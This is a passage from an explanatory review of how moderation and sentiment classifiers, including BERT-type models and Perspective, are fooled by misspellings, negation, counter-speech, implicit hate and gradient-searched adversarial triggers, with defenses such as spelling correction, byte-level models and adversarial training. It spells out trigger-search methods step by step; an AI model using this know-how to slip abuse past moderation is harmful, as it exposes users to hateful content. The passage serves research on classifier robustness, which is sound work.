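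Character-level classifiers also lose their advantage when someone looks for the most damaging edit. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested sentiment classifiers for film reviews by trying one-letter edits to each sentence until the classification changed or no edits remained. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-level classifier, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-level one, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, a widely used language model with a subword tokenizer. In a sample of 50 edited reviews that had fooled a classifier, human readers judged that 48 kept their original sentiment.

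The word-level classifier lost the least because it turns almost every misspelling into the same unknown token, which leaves an attacker few different inputs to try. The other two classifiers treat nearly every misspelling as a new input, and one of these may push the score the wrong way. Character-level classifiers are therefore a reasonable choice against ordinary typos, but a worse one against an attacker who can try many misspellings.

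### Correcting the spelling first

One defense is to repair the text before the classifier scores it. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano put a filter in front of Perspective that looks for near matches to a list of toxic terms and restores the normal spelling. Average scores returned to within 3 percentage points of the original for 21 of the 24 comments with lighter alterations, and for 20 with heavier ones. Processing took about twice as long. They had compiled the list from the same 24 comments, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter handles insults that aren't on it.

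Pruthi and colleagues' corrector works without a list of insults, using a neural network to predict each intended word from its first letter, its last letter, the unordered letters in between and the surrounding words. When the network can't identify a word, the corrector substitutes a neutral one such as "a". The corrector raised BERT's accuracy under one-letter attacks from 45.8% to 75.0%. A version that fell back on a larger vocabulary misrecognized fewer words (6.9% against 10.6%) but protected BERT slightly less, with an accuracy of 73.0%. It produced more distinct outputs from misspelled words, which gave an attacker more to choose from.

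The neutral-word corrector made BERT slightly less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 88.3%. Accuracy on unaltered text fell more, from 89% to 84%, on a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In that task, the corrector had replaced some correctly spelled names.

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels. It raised BERT's accuracy under one-letter attacks only from 45.8% to 47.0%. Gröndahl and colleagues got much better results with predictable alterations. When digits replaced certain letters, the F1 score of their first word-level neural network fell from 0.70 to 0.19, and adversarial training brought it back to 0.71. A fixed substitution gives each word one new spelling to learn, whereas a long word has many possible misspellings. Adversarial training did not help with missing spaces, because each run-together comment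 is a new "word" that will probably never appear again.

Recent work still faces this limit. *ContiGuard* (2026) criticizes existing toxicity classifiers for training on a fixed set of alterations. It instead retrains a classifier as each of nine kinds of alteration appears in turn, which means the defense needs continual maintenance. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that training on pairs of plain and disguised sentences improved detection of disguised toxicity without reducing performance on plain text.

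### Removing the fixed vocabulary

Subword classifiers remain fragile. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of the characters in tweets lowered the F1 score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by 21 points to 76%. Jigsaw's answer was a model with no fixed vocabulary. The model that Lees and colleagues describe takes in text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. At each position $i$ it forms blocks of one to four bytes and scores how useful each block would be as a unit. It then mixes the blocks in proportion to their scores:

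$$\hat X_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\,X_{b,i}$$

Here $X_{b,i}$ is the vector for the block of length $b$, and $P_{b,i}$ is its share of the mixture. Training adjusts these shares along with the rest of the model, so the model learns how to divide up words.

Lees and colleagues tested the newer Perspective model on Civil Comments, replacing up to half of the letters with look-alikes. At every level of alteration, it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones more reliably than the other models they tried, including the older Perspective. All the models got worse as the number of altered letters grew. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, the newer model recovered fully, with an AUC of 0.86.

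The main drawback is speed, because a text has many more bytes than subwords. Combining bytes into blocks and simplifying the network raised training speed from 18 steps a second to 33, but the larger version that Jigsaw deployed still typically took about 200 milliseconds to respond. It was also slightly less accurate on English than a subword model that Jigsaw tailored to online comments (an AUC of 0.977 against 0.982). Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages, none of them English, so it can't be the reason Perspective already handled most of the English misspellings by 2018.

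### Known spellings or understood insults

Perspective may have given the 2017 misspellings higher scores because it had learned to recognize disguised insults in general, or only because its training data by then included more misspellings. Misspellings that people invent themselves are a better test of general recognition than the nine published examples.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences people wrote online, by searching for words that sound alike but are spelled differently. They point out that spell-checkers usually rely on a fixed set of common mistakes and a limit on how many letters may differ, while a person can make a new variant just by repeating a letter. Capital letters can matter too, since RoBERTa distinguishes "democRATs" from "democrats", though the version of BERT they tested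 ignores case.

Ye and colleagues used spellings of this kind to alter one important word in each of 1,339 toxic comments, keeping only alterations that crowd workers found convincing. With a threshold of 50%, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. The next best classifier caught only 55.7% of the altered comments. Four spelling correctors restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words. Perspective had clearly improved since 2017, but a single unusual spelling still made it miss many insults. These results are more consistent with Perspective covering more spellings than with it having a general ability to recognize altered words.

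Even perfect spelling correction would not help a classifier tell insults from harmless uses of the same words. It would change "idiiot" back to "idiot", and the classifier would then score the comment as if it had been spelled correctly. "You're not an idiiot" would score as high as "you're not an idiot", which ends a phrase that scored 73% in Hosseini and colleagues' paper.

New slang is a clearer test of whether a classifier recognizes meaning or only spelling, because the words look normal. In Chinese online slang, for example, "Android" can be an insult for someone of low status. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (*New Terms, New Toxicity*, 2026) tested classifiers on 490 toxic sentences containing such terms. Perspective caught 5.9% of them, although it was right about 74% of a separate set of sentences without new slang. General-purpose language models caught between 56% and 92%. A small one,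 Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 62% to 93% after Cui and colleagues trained it to search the web for unfamiliar terms.

A character-level model would not have solved this problem, since "Android" is spelled correctly. The classifier needs to know how people currently use the word, and a search can supply that without retraining. However, the test favored searching, because Cui and colleagues included a term only if the top Google results supported its toxic meaning. Slang too new or too private to appear in those results would be harder to catch.

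## Negation, quotation, swearing and insults without insulting words

A classifier can recognize every word in a comment and still misjudge it, because the meaning of the words depends on the rest of the sentence. "You're not an idiot" isn't an insult even though it contains an insulting word, and people often quote abuse to condemn it. Hosseini and colleagues tested negation in February 2017 on the same nine phrases in which they had misspelled the insults. A phrase ending in "you're an idiot" scored 84%. Misspelling "idiot" had lowered the score to 20%, but adding "not" lowered it only to 73%. Across the nine phrases, negation lowered scores by 6 to 15 percentage points, and no score fell below 65%.

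### Why "not" barely lowers the score

In seven of the nine phrases, the only edit was a single added "not". The drop from 84% to 73% is 0.66 in log-odds, and the other six phrases fell by between 0.5 and 0.8. A classifier would behave this way if it added up a weight for each word and gave "not" a weight of about −0.7 wherever it appeared. Misspelling "idiot" lowered the log-odds by about 3.0. Perspective didn't work exactly this way, though, because one phrase had a net gain of three "nots" and its log-odds fell by only 0.3.

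Giving "not" a larger weight wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose again that the constant is −2.3 and "idiot" has a weight of 4, so that "you're an idiot" scores 85%. If "not" had a weight of −4, "you're not an idiot" would drop to a reasonable 9%. But "this idiot does not read", which is still an insult, would also drop to 9%, because the sum doesn't include which word "not" applies to.

For sentiment, no set of weights can work at all. Let $b$ be the constant and let $g$, $d$ and $n$ be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not". To classify "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" correctly, the classifier needs

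$$b+g>0,\qquad b+g+n<0,\qquad b+d<0,\qquad b+d+n>0.$$

The first two conditions require $n$ to be negative and the last two require it to be positive.

A neural network can avoid this problem because it combines each word with its neighbors. But negated insults, like harmless comments containing "gay", are probably so rare in the training data that ignoring the "not" adds very little to the network's training loss.

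### Testing one function at a time

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a much larger test, *HateCheck*. They listed 59 things a hate-speech classifier should be able to do, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 of these and wrote short test sentences for each, mostly from templates covering seven groups, such as Muslims, women and disabled people. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, so a classifier that relies on a few words should fail those 11.

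Five trained annotators checked every sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. Röttger and colleagues removed the rest, along with every sentence built from the same templates, which left 3,728.

They tested two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two BERT models they had trained on the two collections of tweets in which Sap and colleagues found dialect bias. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score with a threshold of 50%, because it is closer to hate speech than the toxicity score. The table gives the percentage of sentences each model classified correctly.

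| Test | Correct label | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" and similar | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| "No [group] deserves to die" and similar | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Hate using a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
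| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Hate using profanity | hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
| Harmless profanity | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Perspective was the best of the four overall, but it labelled 96% of the negated sentences as attacks. It also flagged more than 80% of the counter-speech, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". A site that deleted the comments Perspective flagged would remove many replies that object to abuse.

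Perspective did well on one kind of negation, correctly flagging 96.4% of sentences like "[group] lives do not matter", but it also flagged 46% of positive statements about the same groups, such as "I love [group]". Its high score on the negated sentences therefore doesn't show that it processed the "not" correctly.

SiftNinja got 96.2% of the negated sentences right, but only because it labelled almost everything harmless. It caught 9% of the hateful sentences. It flagged slurs more often, catching half of the hateful sentences in the slur test but also flagging more than 80% of the reclaimed uses, which is roughly what one would expect from an incomplete list of banned words.

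The two BERT models have the same design but learned from different tweets, and their results on individual reclaimed slurs differed widely. The one trained on the smaller collection was right about 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of a variant of the n-word, while the other was right about none. For "queer", the first scored 0% and the second 73%. There were only 15 to 19 sentences per word, but differences this large almost certainly come from the training data. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten other languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

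Researchers wrote HateCheck's sentences, which average nine words, so the results don't give the error rate on a real site, where negated hate may be uncommon. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test only rules out one weakness. Failing a test is more informative, especially when a model does far worse than the 50% it would get by guessing.

### Swearing without hostility

Classifiers may still react to rude words, despite the near-perfect results on harmless profanity. The tested models were scoring hate, and profanity was probably a poor clue to hate in their training data. Most people who swear online aren't attacking a group, and most tweets in the smaller collection had the label "offensive", which Röttger and colleagues counted as non-hateful.

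However, Perspective can give harmless swearing a high toxicity score. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 18 harmless sentences containing swear words, including expressions of surprise and congratulations. Perspective scored all 18 as toxic. GPT-3, an early large language model, labelled 83% of them toxic after seeing a few examples of the task. In an earlier test by Gröndahl and colleagues, which Piedras and colleagues cite, adding an expletive before "great" in "You are great" raised its toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82.

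Eighteen sentences are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since Piedras and colleagues designed their test to expose Perspective's weaknesses. Still, Perspective passed 98% of HateCheck's harmless profanity on one score and none of these sentences on another. Whether swearing counts against a comment depends heavily on which property the classifier has learned to predict.

AutoMod, a moderation tool on the live-streaming site Twitch, makes a similar mistake with sensitive terms. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences on a moderate setting and 98.5% on the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way.

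### Hostility without hostile words

Classifiers can also make the reverse error and miss a hostile comment because it contains no obviously hostile word. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group or one of its members. It lists six types: grievance about the supposed privileges of minorities, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and veiled threats. One of its examples, "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white", uses only ordinary words.

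Classifiers have been trained on few such sentences. In the two collections of tweets used to train the BERT models above, about 70% of the hateful tweets contain an expletive, largely because researchers found the tweets by searching for offensive terms. ElSherief and colleagues instead collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and removed those with explicit slurs or abuse. Only 3.2% of the hateful tweets in their collection contain an expletive.

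Shukla and colleagues posted the hateful tweets in this collection to private test channels, and AutoMod blocked 6% of them. They then took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed in another dataset and replaced the name of each group with a slur for it. AutoMod blocked all 110. The comments were already offensive, but AutoMod blocked them only after the slurs were added. Blocking the edited comments wasn't a mistake, since the slurs did make them worse.

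Adding training data in which rude words and group names don't reveal the label helps somewhat. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half from toxic prompts and half from benign ones. Only 1.8% of the statements contain profanity or slurs, and each group appears about equally often in both halves. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, had an AUC of 0.57 on a human-checked sample of the statements, barely better than chance. Training it on the rest raised its AUC to 0.96.

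The gains were smaller on text written by people. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on ElSherief and colleagues' tweets, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on a collection of text that people had written to fool classifiers. Some of the improvement on GPT-3's statements may therefore come from learning how GPT-3 writes. The training labels were also unreliable because they recorded the type of prompt, not a human judgment. Raters found only 68% of the statements generated from a sample of 62 toxic prompts toxic. This fell to 40% when Hartvigsen and colleagues steered GPT-3 towards text that HateBERT would misjudge, so some of the apparent success at fooling the classifier came from milder text.

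Both kinds of error still occur on ordinary news comments. A classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) correctly labeled 94% of 4,000 comments from Civil Comments, but it missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones and flagged 118 that were not toxic. The false positives tended to be strongly worded political or emotional comments, while the missed comments were indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context.

### Negation in sentiment classifiers

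Sentiment classifiers have had the same trouble with "not". Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for writing many simple tests from templates, in *Beyond Accuracy*, a different paper with the same main title. In November 2019 they tested the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows how often each failed. The correct answer is positive or neutral for the first two rows and negative for the third.

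| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

In the last two kinds of sentence, other words separate the negation from the word it reverses, and all five models failed more often on these than on the first kind. The commercial services failed almost every time in the last two rows, even though their owners sold them for use on social media and updated them when customers complained.

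An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained negation, presumably because most of them had other clues to the sentiment. CheckList's sentences lack those clues. RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT but more extensive pretraining, and it failed much less often. This suggests that networks of this kind can learn to handle simple negation, and that the failures on HateCheck come more from training than from an inherent limit of the design.

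### Training on edited reviews

One remedy for a classifier that relies on words that merely accompany a label is to train it on the same words with the opposite label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. One worker changed "is fantastic", describing a world, to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put "deep" and "realistic" in sarcastic quotation marks.

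Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on original reviews, edited reviews or both. The table gives the percentage of test reviews classified correctly by BERT and by a classifier that adds up word weights.

| Training reviews | Word weights, original reviews | Word weights, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
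| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The word-weight classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. Most of the words in an edited review are unchanged, so the sum of their weights still points towards the old sentiment. Training on eleven times as many original reviews raised its accuracy on edited reviews by only 10 points, whereas adding the 1,707 edited reviews to its training data raised it by 36. When trained only on original reviews, BERT lost much less accuracy on edited ones, perhaps because it was pretrained on far more varied text.

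The learned weights help explain the difference. A classifier trained only on original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data "horror" appeared about equally often in good and bad reviews and no longer predicted the label.

The high scores on edited reviews probably overstate the benefit, because the editors had recognizable habits. They often turned a negative review positive by inserting words such as "great" and "best", and a BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Reviews from other sources are a fairer test. With 3,400 training reviews, replacing half of the originals with edited versions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. These gains are modest, and people had to write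 each edited version by hand.

### Do the definition and the missing context excuse the errors?

Some apparent errors may be correct under Perspective's definition of toxicity, which covers rude comments likely to drive people away. A cheerful sentence with an expletive could put some readers off. Raters could also mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, so Perspective may have reproduced their judgments of swearing fairly accurately. Piedras and colleagues can't settle this because they used their own ratings as the standard. If ordinary raters find such sentences toxic, the problem lies more in the definition and the labels than in a shortcut.

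This defense is much weaker for the other cases. HateCheck used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and "No Muslim deserves to die" isn't an attack on identity under any sensible definition. Implicit hate should score highly under Perspective's own definition, since a remark that one's group is inferior is a good reason to leave a discussion. Perspective's definition also has a weak empirical basis. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time on those feeds.

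Some of the missed hostility is more excusable because the text lacks the necessary context. One tweet in ElSherief and colleagues' collection reads "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". It is hateful only if "Americans" means white Americans, which a reader might infer from the account, which belongs to a hate group, but not from the text. Their three raters all agreed on just 45.6% of tweets. A classifier that receives only the text, as Perspective does, cannot reliably get such cases right. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective scored just the first 501 characters, so it could miss a condemnation that followed a long quotation.

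But Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out sentences that need context. They also left out humor, because people disagree about when it is hateful. Their annotators could judge the negated sentences and the counter-speech from the words alone, so a classifier had all the information it needed.

Giving a classifier the surrounding conversation would help only if the classifier could use it. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label almost 3,000 Reddit comments while viewing the thread. Many of the remaining disagreements were between defensible readings, so context doesn't always produce a single right answer. Language models did better than chance at identifying what the comments implied, but still made many mistakes. Identifying what a comment implies is harder than deciding whether it is toxic, but closer to what a moderator has to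 do when the hostility isn't in the words.

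## Searching for the words that move a classifier most

In the tests so far, a person chose an edit, such as misspelling "idiot" or adding "not", and checked how the score changed. A program can instead search for the words that change the score most.

Testing every string would take too long, since a vocabulary of 15,000 words allows more than three trillion three-word strings. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues reduced the work by using a gradient, which measures how quickly a classifier's output changes as each part of the input changes. A single gradient calculation let them estimate the effect of every one-letter edit to a news article. They repeated this step and made a character-level classifier assign the wrong topic, with at least 90% confidence, to more than 90% of the articles. People's accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% when they read the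 altered articles.

HotFlip looks for a separate edit to each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) adapted it in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* to find triggers, short strings that push a classifier towards one label when added to almost any text.

### One step of the search

Suppose the aim is to make a sentiment classifier label positive film reviews as negative. The program puts "the the the" in front of $N$ positive reviews and computes the average loss:

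$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{negative}\mid \text{trigger}+\text{review}_i)$$

If the classifier gives a review a 5% probability of being negative, that review adds 3.0 to the sum. A review with a 90% probability adds only 0.1, so a lower loss means a more effective trigger.

The classifier represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. Let $e$ be the embedding of one word in the trigger, and let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Replacing the word with another whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

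$$(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla L.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation works the same way with two. If the current embedding is $(0, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, three candidate words compare as follows:

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −0.5 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0.2) | 0 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 |

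B gives the largest estimated reduction in the loss, 1.0. C would also reduce the loss, but only slightly, because it is so close to the current word.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the old word to the new one, which is often wrong when their embeddings are very different. For each position in the trigger, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried the 20 words with the best estimates and kept the one with the lowest actual loss. One pass over three positions needs 60 trials instead of 45,000. The program repeats this on new batches of reviews until the trigger stops improving.

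A beam search keeps several promising triggers at each step instead of only the best one. Wallace and colleagues found that this hardly helped with classification, so they kept just one for their word-level sentiment classifier. Trying more candidates at each position helped much more.

### Three words in front of a film review

Wallace and colleagues ran the search on a neural network trained on the film-review data from Socher and colleagues. They excluded words on a published list of sentiment words, because otherwise the program could have put "amazing" in front of every negative review.

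The search for a negative trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The positive trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. None of these words expresses an opinion about the film being reviewed. Fiennes is the surname of two well-known actors, and Blutarsky is a character in the comedy *Animal House*.

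Longer triggers worked better, but the first word had the largest effect. A single word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

Wallace and colleagues tested a second classifier that used ELMo, a language model that builds each word's vector from its letters and context. They searched for a made-up four-character word to put in front of each review. Adding "u^{b" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and adding "m&s~" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

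These results depend on being free to add anything. Ebrahimi and colleagues had also tried their method on a word-level sentiment classifier trained on the same film-review data, but they allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They found only 41 reviews whose label changed after one or two swaps, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. One was a negative review that called the title "a good name" for an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label it positive.

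### Texts built from the classifier alone

*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) found triggers without using any real reviews. The method first builds class impressions, which are texts that make the classifier as confident as possible of one label. It starts with a string of "the"s and replaces the words using the gradient, as before, but with no review attached. One positive impression begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall", and a negative one begins "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived".

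Nobody would write these strings as reviews, but their sentiment is obvious. They suggest that the words this classifier scores most strongly are mostly ones that really express an opinion. They also show that the classifier can be very confident without a sentence or anything for the adjectives to describe.

Singla and colleagues then used 300 class impressions in place of real reviews and searched for triggers that would flip the classifier's predictions on them. "Useless endurance useless" cut accuracy on real positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, and "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan" cut accuracy on negative ones from 80.3% to 8.1%. Triggers they found with 900 real reviews worked about as well, cutting accuracy to 9.6% and 7.9%. So someone with access to the classifier's internals can find effective triggers without seeing its training data.

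### When the new label may be correct

Wallace et al. and Singla et al. count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the original review's label, even though the text now includes the trigger. Someone who reads "useless endurance useless" followed by warm praise might reasonably call the whole text mixed or even negative.

Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the search using the same published list as Wallace and colleagues, but their triggers include "useless", "worthless" and "enjoyable", so the filter evidently failed. They also chose not to test whether words from the sentiment impressions work as triggers, because such words are "bound to change sentiment scores", an objection that applies equally to "useless". The fall from 93.6% to 9.6% shows that three words can outweigh a whole review, but not that the classifier was wrong each time.

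*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem in automated fact-checking. The strongest triggers were often words such as "not" and "nowhere", which changed the claim so that the new label was correct. The search was therefore given a second model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, to favor triggers that left the claim's meaning intact.

Human labels for the altered texts are a more direct check. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, trained a network to imitate gradient search on their own toxicity classifier. Of the toxic comments the network altered, 42% no longer counted as toxic under Perspective. In a separate check, raters judged 87.6% of altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones. The small difference makes it fairly clear that the comments had kept their meaning and the classifiers were wrong.

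"Zoning tapping fiennes" is more convincing than "useless endurance useless" for the same reason. A reader may find the first phrase baffling but would hardly take it as a judgment of the film.

### A simpler search does almost as well

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, compared several ways of choosing a trigger for one film-review classifier. They didn't exclude sentiment words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after they added each three-word trigger.

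| Method | Negative trigger | Accuracy on positive reviews | Positive trigger | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 91.0% | – | 89.3% |
| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 9.3% |
| Random candidates | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% | captivates unforgettable sensual | 20.3% |
| Chosen by hand | bad bad bad | 37.8% | "positive", repeated | 47.2% |
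| Frequent words for the label | bad much characters | 38.1% | good funny comedy | 44.2% |

To find the "random" triggers, a program drew candidates at random from the whole vocabulary, tested them on the classifier and kept the ones with the lowest loss. The result shows that trial and error can find a strong trigger, and that the gradient mainly improves the choice of candidates. It doesn't show that any three negative words would do almost as well as an optimized trigger. Triggers chosen without feedback from the classifier, such as "bad bad bad", were much weaker.

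Even so, "bad bad bad", a phrase chosen without any search, made the classifier label as negative more than half of the positive reviews it had previously got right. As with "useless", some of those new labels may be defensible.

Oddly, "zoning tapping fiennes" left Wallace and colleagues' classifier with lower accuracy (29.1%) than "bad bad bad" left this one (37.8%). The comparison is only suggestive because the classifiers may differ. But if sentiment words were the main way to change the score, a search that excluded them should have been much less effective.

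Adversarial training offers some protection. Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly searched for triggers and retrained the classifier on reviews containing them. After 100 rounds, its accuracy on negative reviews under a new attack had risen from 3% to 49%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews.

### Comparing triggers with the training data

When a trigger changes the score but not the meaning, there are two main explanations. Its words may have been correlated with the label in training, which makes the trigger a lexical shortcut. Or the text may be so unlike the training data that the score depends on how the classifier happens to handle unfamiliar input. A shortcut should also cause errors on ordinary reviews, while the second problem may never affect anyone who writes normally.

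Counting words in the training data is a simple way to start. Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, so its PMI with the toxic label is log 6, or about 1.8. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0.

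The results were clearest for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Among pairs whose second sentence did follow from the first, adding "nobody" to the second sentence changed a model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts" 99.4% of the time. "Nobody" also had the highest PMI of any word with the "contradicts" label. Wallace and colleagues then picked words by PMI alone. Adding "tv" reduced accuracy on these pairs to 1.5%, and "naked" reduced it to 3.8%. Adding "nobody" might change a sentence's meaning, but adding "tv" hardly creates a contradiction. PMI alone was enough to find words that cause errors, which is strong evidence of a shortcut.

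The method was less successful on other tasks. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), words chosen from the training data could fool a classifier that detects unfair contract clauses, but optimized triggers worked better. When Wallace and colleagues tried the method on question answering, the best of 20 triggers built from high-PMI words was only slightly better than a trigger containing only the false answer. Some words in their optimized triggers never appeared near a real answer of that type in the data.

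Wallace and colleagues didn't report PMI for their sentiment triggers, but Singla and colleagues did for the words in their class impressions. On average, these words ranked above 74% of the vocabulary for the positive label and 78% for the negative one. Random words would average about 50%, so these words tend to occur with their labels, though less strongly than "nobody" does.

Rare words complicate the comparison. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report that "zoning", "tapping" and "fiennes" appear an average of 14 times each in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews. If 5,000 words each appeared five times, with each appearance equally likely to be in a positive or negative example, about 156 of them would appear only in negative examples by chance. A classifier could learn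 these associations, and a search through the whole vocabulary would tend to find them. Such a trigger would reflect a real pattern in the training data that needn't hold in other reviews.

Made-up strings such as "u^{b" are the clearest example of off-distribution text. Film reviewers presumably never wrote this string, so it can't have appeared with negative labels in the training data. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a related failure, in which a model remains highly confident even after researchers delete so many words from a text that people can no longer tell what the answer should be. A model can therefore be highly confident about text unlike anything in its training data.

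### Restricting the search to fluent text

Another way to separate the two explanations is to restrict the search to triggers that resemble ordinary language. If these triggers don't move the classifier, the original ones probably worked because they were strange.

Song and colleagues searched for trigger phrases using a text generator that was trained on a large collection of ordinary English sentences and turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their program searched over those numbers, staying close to the starting point so that the phrases remained fairly natural, and excluded sentiment words. They compared the results with those from Wallace and colleagues' method, using eight-word triggers for both.

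| Reviews | No trigger | Fluent trigger | Accuracy with fluent trigger | Accuracy with unrestricted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.0% | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative | 82.6% | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The fluent triggers kept most of the effect, so a trigger doesn't have to be gibberish to work. They also contain plausible shortcuts, since "accident" and "empty" sound negative and "deeply affected" resembles praise for a moving film. A shorter trigger, "combined energy efficiency", has nothing to do with films, but it reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 20.0%.

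The remaining gap between the fluent and unrestricted triggers could come from off-distribution quirks or from the restricted program having fewer phrases to choose from. Raters judged only 44% of the fluent triggers natural, compared with 23% of the unrestricted ones and 83% of real review text.

Arockiaraj and colleagues instead limited their search to common sequences of parts of speech and penalized phrases to which GPT-2, an early language model, assigned low probability. The penalty works much like the KL penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. One trigger they found was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The triggers reduced the classifier's accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. They are fluent, but because they are also insults or praise, they provide little evidence about shortcuts. A fluency test also needs to exclude sentiment words, as Song and colleagues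 did.

### Trying a trigger on another classifier

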